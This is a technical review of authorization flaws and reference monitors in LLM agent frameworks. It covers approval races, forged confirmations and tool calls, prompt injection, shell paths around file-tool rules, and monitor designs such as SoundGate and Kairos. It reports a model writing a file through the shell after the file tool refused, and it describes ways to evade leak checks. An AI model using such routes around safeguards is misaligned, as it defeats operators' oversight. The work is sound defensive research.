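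Both timing faults break Saltzer's rule about current authority. The action was allowed when it started, and the framework had no way to withdraw permission before the action took effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a more modest rule: no tool may start after the framework accepts a stop. It also requires the framework to withdraw any open approval request, because otherwise someone could click "allow" on a request still on the screen and trigger an action in a run that had already stopped. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool start after a stop, so the safer design checks before every tool starts.

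In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested for repeated actions again in August, using newer releases. After the test killed a running process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, although according to its documentation, restoring a run does not repeat them. Khan also had several processes answer one pending approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, the action ran once for every process, so one human approval could trigger several payments. When the answers arrived one after another, the extra ones had no effect.

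The reverse can also happen. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Google's ADK, another agent framework, could lose an approved action when a person answered parallel requests. This fault fails closed, and somebody is likely to notice it.

### How often models trigger the fault

The scripted tests show what the frameworks permit, but an action escapes in practice only if a model requests it alongside another call. Khan gave five models ten short tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they did this. The rate was 14% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was close to zero for the other three, but they also made no parallel calls in a control test with only harmless tools, so Khan suspected the service that connected them. The rate for Llama 3.3 was 8% through another provider.

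Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph agent and used the three tasks most likely to cause trouble:

| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the approval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Every time a model requested the combination, the action ran without waiting for approval. Khan acknowledges that this was nearly certain in advance, because the test agent put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The figure of 215 mostly measures how often these models make parallel calls on tasks that encourage them, not how often developers build agents with the approval in the wrong place.

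The rate was much lower on ordinary tasks. Khan also examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. They requested a consequential action in 71 turns, but never together with a harmless lookup, the combination seen in the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns with a consequential action, while Claude never did.

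This caution varies by model, so a framework can't rely on it. When Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are not rare on τ-bench, where 60 of the 165 reference solutions include two or more changes. The best models now available are well ahead of those tested and may behave differently. Khan calls the everyday risk latent, which seems right.

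### Thirteen public reports

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for similar failures and found 13 reports from other people, covering LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about replay, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its user had cancelled it.

The five reports on parallel approvals are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they concern answers that went to the wrong request or restarted the wrong work. In one LangGraph bug, simultaneous approval requests from three tools got the same ID, so the user could answer only one. None of the five users reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding. This may be rare, or it may go unnoticed because a person who rejects a request has little reason to check whether another action has already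 run.

Maintainers have fixed some related faults. In January 2026 LangGraph's developers closed three bugs in the handling of parallel approvals. They have also merged a partial fix for steps that ask for approval. One of them opened an issue about steps with two pending requests, which was still open as a proposed enhancement in July. Khan reported a separate fault: LangGraph saves its progress in an order that could make it repeat an action after a crash. Several other developers reproduced that fault, and three proposed fixes followed. No maintainer appears to have responded publicly to the main finding about parallel actions.

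### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that decides when each action may take effect. The developer puts a wrapper around every consequential tool. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the number of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate keeps four lists and goes through these rules in order until one applies:

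```
run is on the cancelled list     ->  refuse
action is on the released list   ->  refuse as a duplicate
action is on the rejected list   ->  refuse
action needs approval            ->  add it to the pending list and hold it
anything else                    ->  add it to the released list and release it
```

Suppose an agent in run 17 tries to pay invoice 204, and payments need approval. The payment isn't on any list, so SoundGate adds it to the pending list and holds it. A lookup on another branch continues, because lookups don't go through the gate. When a person approves the payment, SoundGate moves it to the released list, and the wrapper pays the invoice. If the framework then restarts the step, the wrapper submits the same payment again and SoundGate refuses it as a duplicate.

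If the person had rejected the payment, SoundGate would have refused every later attempt in that run. If someone had cancelled run 17 first, SoundGate would have dropped the pending payment. A leftover worker thread could still have tried to submit the payment, but the first rule would have blocked it.

None of the four lists records whether a run is waiting for approval, so an action that the developer marks as not needing approval will still go ahead during a pause. SoundGate stops the parallel action by attaching the approval to the action itself, wherever it is in the agent, so the developer still has to mark every action that matters.

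The wrapper must also use the same key each time it retries a payment and a different key for each new payment. If two payments share a key, SoundGate rejects the second, and somebody will probably notice. If the wrapper creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat. Khan describes both mistakes as failing safely, but creating a new key for each attempt brings back the risk of paying twice when the payment needs no approval.

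A gap also remains between the release and the payment. SoundGate can't recall a payment that it released just before someone cancelled the run. If the agent's machine crashes after the release but before the payment, SoundGate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, so the invoice may stay unpaid. That is usually better than paying twice, but somebody has to check for unpaid invoices.

### What Khan proved and tested

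Khan proved four properties of a mathematical model of these rules. SoundGate never releases an action that needs approval before a person approves it, and it never releases a rejected action, the same action twice, or anything from a cancelled run. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. An exhaustive search covered every order of events in small systems, the largest with about 75 million possible states. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

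The proofs are about the model, and the evidence that the actual program matches it comes from testing. Khan sent the same 12 million random operations to both and found no difference. The work also exposed two bugs. In one, resubmitting a held action without the approval requirement released it, and a later approval could release it again. In the other, a late rejection could put an action on the rejected list after its release. These bugs illustrate why Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely.

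With SoundGate in place, the action did not go through in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench tasks with the gate and 20 without it, approving each change immediately. All 20 changes went through, and the gate added about one millisecond to each. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out occasional harm, and real approvals take much longer.

Khan designed SoundGate, wrote the tests and ran them. An independent test would be more convincing, particularly one that used tools and agents built by other people.

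### Getting every action to the gate

All of this assumes complete mediation, as Khan states plainly. If a tool acts without asking SoundGate, the proofs have nothing to say about it. Khan describes several ways to meet the assumption:

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping tools by convention | Every tool that the developer wraps | Any tool that the developer forgets |
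| Static linter, which searches the code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to functions on a list of consequential ones | Functions missing from the list, indirect calls, and code inside outside libraries |
| Isolated network for the tool's process | All of its network traffic | File changes, shared memory and local messages to other programs |
| Kernel filter on the process's connections | Connections and messages to any network address except SoundGate's | File changes, shared memory and local messages to other programs |

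The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it can take much longer than writing it. The linter helps find them, but it can't follow indirect calls, and neither could several of the kernel tools before PeX. Someone also has to list the consequential functions first.

If wrappers are the only control, a tool the developer forgot to wrap runs unchecked and raises no error. Adding either form of network control makes the kernel refuse the tool's connection, so the developer discovers the omission the first time the tool runs. Khan also recommends blocking io_uring on any kernel where connections made through it would bypass the filter.

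Network controls suit the actions in Khan's tests, such as emails, payments and deployments. They protect much less against a coding agent, which can do plenty of damage by deleting local files. In a further test, a kernel filter blocked file writes, local sockets and shared memory. Because most coding tools have to write files, Khan used Landlock, a Linux security module, to allow writes in one working folder. Within that folder, the kernel no longer forces a tool to go through SoundGate before writing.

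Payments raise a similar problem because SoundGate only approves or denies them, and the tool makes the payment. Khan's tests under network isolation used harmless local actions that needed no outside connection, but a real payment tool must connect to the bank after approval. If its process can open that connection at any time, it can also pay without approval. Ostia's design would avoid this because the trusted program would make the payment, but that program would then need the bank credentials and the code for every kind of action it carried out.

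## Published gaps in agent tool wrappers, 2025–2026

A payment tool that can connect to the bank without going through SoundGate has a second route to the money. Coding agents often have a second route to files. Besides tools for reading and editing files, they have a tool that runs shell commands, which can also open files.

### File rules that do not bind the shell

Users restrict Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, each rule names a tool and can also specify what the rule covers, such as a particular path. If a rule denies the Read tool access to a file of passwords, Claude Code checks the rule before the tool runs and refuses the call. But a script started from the shell can open the same file without calling the Read tool, so the rule doesn't stop it.

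A rule can also refuse a shell command, but Claude Code has to apply it before the command starts, and the text of a command doesn't always show which files a program will open. According to a University of Vermont guide, shell commands and file tools reach the same files, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. XFS similarly had two routes to a symbolic link, with a separate SELinux rule for each.

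Anthropic provides a sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code. The operating system enforces the sandbox on each command and every process the command starts. The user sets which files and network domains the commands can reach. These limits apply while a command runs, so Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval each time.

The sandbox has the opposite gap. It doesn't cover Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers (separate programs that supply extra tools) or hooks, which in Claude Code are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. Anyone who wants to protect the password file therefore has to write the restriction twice, and the University of Vermont guide shows that the two versions behave differently:

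| | Permission rules | Sandbox file rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The built-in file tools, and whether any other tool may start | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| What enforces them | Claude Code, before the tool runs | The operating system, while the command runs |
| If two rules conflict | An administrator's ban always wins | Permission to read beats a ban on reading, so users can widen access |

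An administrator could easily miss the difference shown in the last row. Users can't override a ban set in the permission rules, but if the administrator copies that ban into the sandbox's settings, users can override the copy.

Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend using both the permission rules and the sandbox, and note that the sandbox is off by default. Without it, the permission rules are the only layer. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user starts it inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. Some commands can't run in the sandbox, for instance if they need a network host that isn't on the allowed list. Claude Code sends these back to the permission rules and asks the user about any that the rules don't already allow. This fallback is sensible, but the decision again depends on the text of the command.

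Users can also switch off the permission prompts altogether. Anthropic advises doing this only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, and lets administrators disable the option.

### A confirmation for a different action

Google added a confirmation step to its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in September 2025, according to the release notes *github google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025). It lets developers hold a tool call until a person confirms it. The session history records the model's original call, and the confirmation arrives later as another event. ADK then has to make sure the action it is about to run is the one the person saw.

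NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), published on 29 July, lists three things that ADK did not check:

| What ADK did not check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool was registered to this agent | A confirmation could start a tool that the developer had not given the agent |
| Whether the tool needed confirmation | A confirmation could start a tool that never asks for one |
| Whether the arguments matched the original call | A confirmation that should have covered a $20 refund could start one for $2,000 |

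Someone who could add or change events in the history could therefore forge a confirmation and use a feature meant to restrict tools to run one without authorization.

The mismatch in arguments resembles the file-lock fault in Linux 2.4.9, in which the kernel could lock a different file from the one approved. However, ADK's fault did not depend on timing. ADK did not compare the confirmation with the original call, even if that call stayed unchanged in the history.

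Google rated the fault critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to the details of the score, a demonstration of the attack was public, but Google knew of no real attempts. The attacker also needs a way to alter the history, which may be hard if the application keeps the history on its own server and much easier if it accepts history from users.

Google fixed the fault in version 2.5.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists every earlier version, back to 0.1.0, as affected. That range is probably too broad, since the confirmation step did not exist before 1.14.0. Neither entry describes the fix, but the obvious one is to add the three missing comparisons.

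### Requests that did not come from the model

Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes a toolkit for building AI applications. Two of the toolkit's packages let an application run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox. Some tools run on the host machine, outside the sandbox, where they can look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. A relay carries requests from the sandbox to these tools.

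The relay should have accepted only tool calls that the model had made. But on Linux, it had a fallback that accepted a request if the sending process's command line contained the path of an approved helper script. NIST's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes this flaw for Codex, and its *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describes it for OpenCode. A command line is the text that started a program. It is weak evidence of which program sent the request, and it doesn't show that the model made a tool call.

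Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious build script, could therefore use the host's tools. Garfinkel had described this as one of several indirect routes, in which sandboxed code acts through a service outside the sandbox that has more rights. The model would not have made a matching tool call, so a log of its calls would have had no entry for the action.

Vercel removed the fallback in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode one. The relay now requires a short-lived authorization that works only once. The software issues it on seeing the model make a call, and the request must match that call's tool name and input exactly. ADK had lacked a match of this kind. (The entry for the Codex package appears to give the OpenCode package's name by mistake, which could mislead somebody searching for it.)

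According to NIST's entry, anyone who can't update can instead keep the Codex package away from untrusted code or give it only harmless host tools. Both faults are rated 6.3, or medium, in their entries. An attacker must already have code running in the sandbox, but could then do serious harm to the systems behind the tools.

In August, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disclosed a related fault in its AgentCore harness, a hosted service that runs agents for customers. (A harness is the software that runs a model's loop and its tools.) A caller sends the service a list of messages, and the model normally reads them and decides whether to call a tool. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message already contained a tool call, the service could run that tool without first running the model. The service treated any message in that form as the model's own output.

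The caller had to be logged in and could reach only the tools the customer had set up. By 31 July AWS had changed the service to reject any request whose last message contains a tool call from the caller. Customers didn't have to do anything, because AWS runs the software.

How much a caller gained from this is debatable. AWS's *Security and access controls*, part of the service's documentation, says that anyone who passes the login check has access to the configured tools, so such a caller could have asked the model to use one. But the model might have refused, and the direct route also skipped security controls attached to the model call. Customers who relied on those controls lost a real check. The model's own refusal was a weak check to begin with, since nobody can analyse a language model as completely as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

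The documentation also describes a check on results returned to the service. When a tool runs in the customer's own program, the service stores the model's call and waits for the result. It resumes the call only if the result matches a pending call in the same session.

This protection covers only the harness. When customers deploy their own agent code on the underlying AgentCore Runtime, AWS leaves them to reject or remove forged tool calls in that code. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes the same behaviour as a known property. The toolkit's Python version runs a tool call in the latest message without first calling the model, because it trusts the history it receives.

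Strands Agents advises developers to build the history only from data that their application controls. If they can't, they should remove tool calls from the end of the history until the last message contains none. Removing one message may not be enough, because the message before it can also contain a call. Even after all these calls are removed, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can mislead the model about what has already happened.

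### Permission to use a tool, but for what?

Vercel's repair establishes that the model made a request, but the request may still be unacceptable. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the model may follow them. The wrapper then receives a real tool call from the model with values the attacker chose. Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy.

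*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines how agent frameworks handle access to tools. It distinguishes a capability gate, which controls the tools an agent can use, from authorization of each call. For example, a support agent may need the refund tool, but that doesn't mean it should be able to refund any amount to anyone.

The June audit covered LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. For fixed versions of the public code, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check on a call's actual values between the model's proposal and the tool's action. To count, the check had to be on by default, follow fixed rules and fail closed. All three had a capability gate, and none had the check on values:

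| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, usually, that the input has the right form | Whether the values are allowed; callbacks can observe a call but are not a dependable veto |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether the values are allowed; a person approves the call only if the tool's author arranged it |
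| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | Whether the amount, customer or payment is allowed |

A format check accepts an attacker's account number as well as the correct one, because both are valid account numbers. As with io_uring's command hook, a check runs on every call but can't distinguish calls that should be allowed from calls that should be blocked.

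Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the finding by running LangChain with a mock payment system. A fixed script replaced the model and proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. The Stripe finding comes from reading the public code, and Stripe's remote service may make further checks that the audit did not cover.

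The audit presents these as design choices and doesn't call them vulnerabilities. That seems fair, since a general-purpose framework can't come with a list of the accounts a particular shop should pay. Somebody who knows the business has to write that policy. The framework could still provide a hook where every call is checked against the policy, as LSM does in the kernel, and refuse consequential calls when there is no policy.

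Mellafe Zuvic's repair, ScopeGate, checks calls between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the tool is on the operator's list, any restricted values are on their own lists, and any payment is within a limit. Some tools also need a key that limits repeated actions. If the gate hits an error, it refuses the call. None of the lists may come from a model, even indirectly, because text that corrupts the call could then corrupt the list too.

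An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for the result of a meaningless calculation. Its rule refused only amounts greater than the limit, and NaN is never greater than anything. The current version follows Saltzer's preference for listing what is permitted. It accepts only finite numbers between zero and the limit, which excludes NaN.

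ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed set. A language model then made 40 attempts to get past it, and was given the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 unauthorised calls among these attempts. Nine others were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that the gate allowed. In a separate control, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten is too few to establish that it rarely refuses legitimate calls, because a gate that wrongly refused one in five would still allow all ten about a tenth of the time.

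Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often models attempt forbidden calls when injected text presents the action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models did so 60% of the time and 15 flagship models did so 19% of the time. These attempts took place in a sandbox, and the averages are reported without margins of error, but the results suggest that a framework can't leave this check to the model.

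The audit covered calls by a single agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (September 2026) points out that systems in which agents pass work to each other face further threats, such as a stolen credential or a compromised agent that receives part of another agent's authority.

### Four frameworks and one small model

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four frameworks used GPT-4o mini. An attack counted as successful only if its forbidden effect occurred, so proposing a harmful command without running it did not count.

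One experiment closely matches the audit. Four agents had permission only to summarise a report, but they also had tools to read, encode and write files. Malicious instructions told them to read a secret, encode it and write the result to a report. All four read the secret, but they differed in how far they carried out the remaining steps. Each tool was available for a legitimate purpose, and nothing checked whether the task needed it.

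| What the experiment tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining permitted tools to read a secret | All four agents read it |
| Redirecting a symbolic link after the check | All four agents read the wrong file |
| Listing a path outside the permitted folder | All four refused, with protection in place |
| Passing decoded instructions to a component that could create files | Three created the file, and LangChain created one with the wrong name |
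| Delegating a forbidden read to an agent with more rights | All four revealed the secret without an authorization check, and none with one |
| Forging a reviewer's approval | All four acted on it without separate verification, and none with it |

The symbolic-link test reproduced a race that Garfinkel had described in Janus. Lazer and colleagues' AutoGen version split the work between two agents, one that validated the path and another that read the file, so the second agent was relying on an old approval. The protection against outside paths would not have helped. In three frameworks it worked out a path's real location and compared that with the permitted folder, which is only reliable if the location doesn't change before the read. (OpenClaw used a sandbox for this test.)

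Three simple styles of prompt injection failed in every framework. A fourth presented a secret file as necessary for a complete summary. Every agent except AutoGen's opened the file, but none repeated the secret in its answer. In a test with harmful shell commands, LangChain's agent accepted the instructions, but an approval step stopped the commands. The other three agents resisted the instructions on their own.

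Lazer and colleagues also planted false claims in the agents' conversation history, and the agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of responses, depending on the framework. They treat this as a problem of information reliability, not access control. A tool wrapper would not have prevented it, because the agents took no forbidden action.

The comparison is better evidence about how people build agents than about the frameworks. For the delegation and forged-approval tests, the researchers built one version without the check and another with it, so the identical results across all four frameworks are unsurprising. Most of the results are also verdicts rather than failure rates. GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models, which may be harder to fool. The symbolic-link fault would probably persist with a better model, though, because the agent was doing a legitimate task when the file changed.

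### How people found the gaps

AWS credits two outsiders, Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber, with reporting its fault. The public entries for ADK and the two Vercel packages don't list a finder. Mellafe Zuvic found the missing value checks by auditing source code, then ran two of the frameworks to confirm them. Lazer and colleagues relied on tests. Anthropic describes the limits of Claude Code's file rules in its own documentation.

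None of these accounts mentions an automated static analysis like CQUAL or PeX. Mellafe Zuvic's "static bypass suite" is the fixed set of 48 calls, used as test inputs for a running gate. Reading the code by hand was practical because each framework sends its tool calls through very few functions, much as Janus intercepted every request at the system-call interface. A tool like AutoISES would not have helped with the missing value checks, because it infers rules from existing checks and none of these frameworks had a value check by default.

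Static analysis could do more in the applications that developers build on the frameworks, and Khan's linter is a modest example.

The official categories don't make related faults easy to find either. NIST's entries class the ADK and Vercel faults as incorrect authorization, while AWS calls its own fault insufficient input validation. In all four cases, the software accepted a request without checking that it matched a call the model had made.

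## Placing the check below the agent's tools

Vercel's repaired relay accepts a request only if it matches a tool call from the model. But a script that opens its own network connection bypasses the relay, so better matching won't stop it. Several groups published reference monitors for agents in 2026, and all of them depend on every consequential action passing through their check. Some leave it to the developer to ensure this. One, Kairos, puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks everything that comes out.

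### A virtual machine with three exits

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a system that runs an unmodified coding agent, its tools and every program it starts in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Three channels connect the machine to the outside:

| Channel | What it carries | How Kairos intercepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reads and writes in the user's working folder | A program on the host carries out each operation |
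| Network | All outgoing traffic | A firewall rule sends it to a proxy, which decrypts it |
| Terminal | The user's task and the agent's answer | The terminal connects to the host, which records the exchange but does not hold it |

A tool wrapper checks only the actions that an agent submits as tool calls. In Kairos, if the agent writes a script that deletes a file from the working folder, the virtual machine has to ask the host to delete it, exactly as it would if the agent had used its file tool. The monitor receives the same request either way. Nobody has to list the agent's tools or anticipate the script, and an update to the agent doesn't open a new path. (Khan's SoundGate can use the kernel to force network connections through its check, but Kairos covers the working folder too.)

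Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees: every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. They do not cover an escape from the virtual machine or a covert channel, such as a signal hidden in the timing of permitted requests.

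The guarantees also depend on the three channels being the only ones, so Kairos still requires the assumption of complete mediation, but it makes that assumption much easier to check. An operator can read the virtual machine's configuration to see what it connects to, whereas nobody can list every script an agent might write. If the operator forgets to attach a device, the system fails closed because the agent can't use that device.

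The connection to the company that runs the model is a weaker point. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through, on the assumption that the company does not help the attacker. If the company also runs tools on its own servers, such as a web search, Kairos would not check what those tools do. Similarly, Kairos can check a request to a remote service but not what the service does next.

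Kairos is also weak on Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the monitor completely. Its trusted code includes the host operating system, the software that runs the virtual machine, and the proxy. Hempel and colleagues assume this code is correct. Kairos holds file changes in overlayfs, the part of Linux where Moore fixed missing checks on mapped memory in 2026. The missing checks alone would not let an agent out of the virtual machine, but they show that the trusted code is still changing and still has faults.

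### Holding an effect until there is more evidence

Complete mediation lets the monitor refuse any harmful effect, but the monitor still has to recognise which effects are harmful. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent following a setup guide from the web that includes installing a script to run each time someone saves a version of the project. The script might be malicious, but refusing all such scripts would break ordinary work because many legitimate projects use them.

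Kairos can therefore also defer the decision instead of releasing or refusing an effect. It writes the script to a separate layer, so the agent finds it in the folder while the real folder stays unchanged. The agent carries on and saves a version, which runs the script. When the script tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, Kairos refuses the request. The attempt is good evidence against the script, so Kairos discards the script too.

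Network requests are harder to defer. If a request changes something and the agent needs only confirmation that it succeeded, the proxy can hold the request and return a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a page, Kairos must decide before sending the request.

The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each effect, Kairos applies these rules in order:

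```
a rule forbids the effect                       ->  refuse
its key values come from trusted sources, and
its data may go to this destination             ->  release
anything else                                   ->  defer
```

The key values are those that control what an action does, such as a recipient or a command. The address an email summary goes to must come from a trusted source, but its text doesn't have to. Kairos would release a request carrying only public data if the address came from the user's task, and defer the same request if the address came from an email.

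A separate decision-maker, either a person or a language model, decides whether to allow each deferred effect. It receives the user's task, the record of events and the origin of each value. It can allow only what the policy deferred, so it can't override a refusal. If the call to a model fails or returns an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

Kairos can't follow a value through the agent's model, so it compares text. It checks whether a key value matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. To detect leaked secrets, it searches outgoing data for pieces of sensitive text. An agent can defeat this search by encoding the secret. The encoded data must still pass through the monitor, but the monitor may release it by mistake.

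Deferring also has practical drawbacks. Kairos can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so another effect that needs holding forces a decision on the first group. If Kairos discards the group, it can't erase the false success from the agent's memory, so it sends the agent a notice instead.

### What the tests measured

Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in content the agent reads. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo rewrites its attacks over six rounds to get past the protection.

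| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack, unprotected | Tasks completed with no attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Most of the attacks that still worked on AutoDojo used tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document. The model that settled deferred effects then treated the document's instructions as the user's.

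In AgentDojo runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting that model. Refusing everything the policy would have deferred made no measurable difference to security, but the agent then completed only 42.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.1% with deferral.

Kairos worked less well on long tasks. Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps often depended on a held effect. Tasks that had to continue past one hold succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those with two or more holds succeeded at 62%.

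These results test Kairos's decisions, but the argument that a script can't get around it rests on its design. The benchmarks' tools are simulated objects in memory, so there were no real files or connections for a virtual machine to intercept. Instead, an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter also supplied tool names and arguments that the monitor would not get from a real file operation or network request, so Kairos might make worse decisions in actual use.

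The real boundary alone added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Consulting the second model increased token use by 18% on ordinary tasks and 34% under attack.

### Three monitors at the tool call

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a proxy between an agent and its tool servers designed to catch leaks that follow a refusal. Suppose the monitor refuses to let an agent read a protected file, and the agent then tells an outsider by email that the file exists. The email contains nothing from the file, but the agent learned from the refusal that the file exists. To prevent this, the monitor records each refusal, links it to the agent's next call and blocks that call. As published, the rule seems too strict, because blocking a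 call is itself a refusal, so the monitor would have to block the following call too.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three hand-built attacks without a live model. The monitor blocked all three, while a simpler version missed them all. The claim of complete mediation depends on the monitor being the only proxy between the agent and the tools, with no other path in the planned deployment. Chinaei acknowledges that this is "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee".

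*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) has the strongest proofs of the three. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The core tracks permissions that an agent uses up, and widening one can block a call that was allowed before. Suppose a task has one permission to delete file B and another to delete file A, and Agenra always uses the first that fits. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves none for B. The agent can also now delete A twice. Agenra can certify that a change to the permissions preserves every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed.

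The proofs cover the core's decisions, but not the Python code that passes each call to the core and then runs the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore require that both the monitor and the path from its decision to the tool be protected. Their own separation between the agent and the monitor does not contain arbitrary Python code. They list complete mediation among the unproved premises, and warn that a framework would break it by logging a refusal and running the tool anyway. A tool can also do more than its declaration states. In one of their tests, a tool declared fewer file deletions than it made, and the monitor let an undeclared one through.

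The third monitor, FORGE, comes from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, and checks the graph against rules in Datalog, a language for database queries. One rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule blocks an action that sends information outside if the action depends on both untrusted input and a secret. Other rules pass the "untrusted" and "secret" labels along the graph, so an email inherits them from a document several steps earlier.

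FORGE's guarantee has two conditions. The monitor must intercept every action the policy covers before it takes effect, and the graph must accurately record what happened. To meet the first, the software adds checks to the tool-calling functions of several frameworks and to two common Python libraries for web requests. Palumbo and colleagues say in an appendix that this prevents actions from going around the framework. Their limitations section is more accurate. They say there that a program can still write directly to a network socket, and that they offer no guarantee for actions outside the instrumented code.

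Suppose a script reads a salary file and sends it out over its own connection, which none of these monitors intercepts. The monitors would go on checking other calls, but with false records:

| Monitor | What its records would get wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic Reference Monitor | The log would pass its test for tampering but have no entry for the transfer |
| Agenra | The count of messages sent would be too low, so the core might allow another |
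| FORGE | The graph would not show that the agent had read the salaries, so a later email containing them could look harmless |

The guarantees would still hold for the calls each monitor received, but they would no longer show what the agent had done. With Agenra and FORGE, one missed action could also lead to a wrong decision about a call the monitor did check. An unmonitored channel out of Kairos's virtual machine would be at least as bad, because none of Kairos's three guarantees would apply to it.

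### A check protects one path

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems across 116 textbook mechanisms. It finds 11 in the agents in much the same form and judges 65 to be missing, mostly protections such as privilege levels and tamper-proof logs. It also grades defenses for agents against Anderson's three requirements. Rules written in the prompt meet none of the three, because the model may not follow the rules and injected text can override them.

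Formal policy enforcement of the kind in FORGE met all three requirements, including the one that nothing bypass it. This grade seems to conflict with the limitations FORGE lists, unless it is read narrowly. Li and colleagues explain that the requirements are used to judge a mechanism, not a whole system, and that even a check placed outside the model protects only the path on which it runs. The grade therefore means that no text the model produces can defeat the check, but the system may still have a path without one.

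They demonstrated the problem on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using the same language model in each. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. In that mode, a shell command could write outside that folder in all three agents. When a real model did the task in Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model found this other way to finish the task without anyone attacking the agent.

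Network access had the same gap. The built-in web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but shell commands could reach an internal host in all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI reached that host in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code never reached it because its model never tried to, although a shell command could have done so.

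A boundary around the agent would catch these actions, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect the agent's interior. All three agents loaded a forged entry in a saved session as if the user had written it. Kairos would not prevent this inside its virtual machine, but it should still check the resulting effects against the task that came through the terminal, which the forged entry can't change.

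### What a network request leaves out

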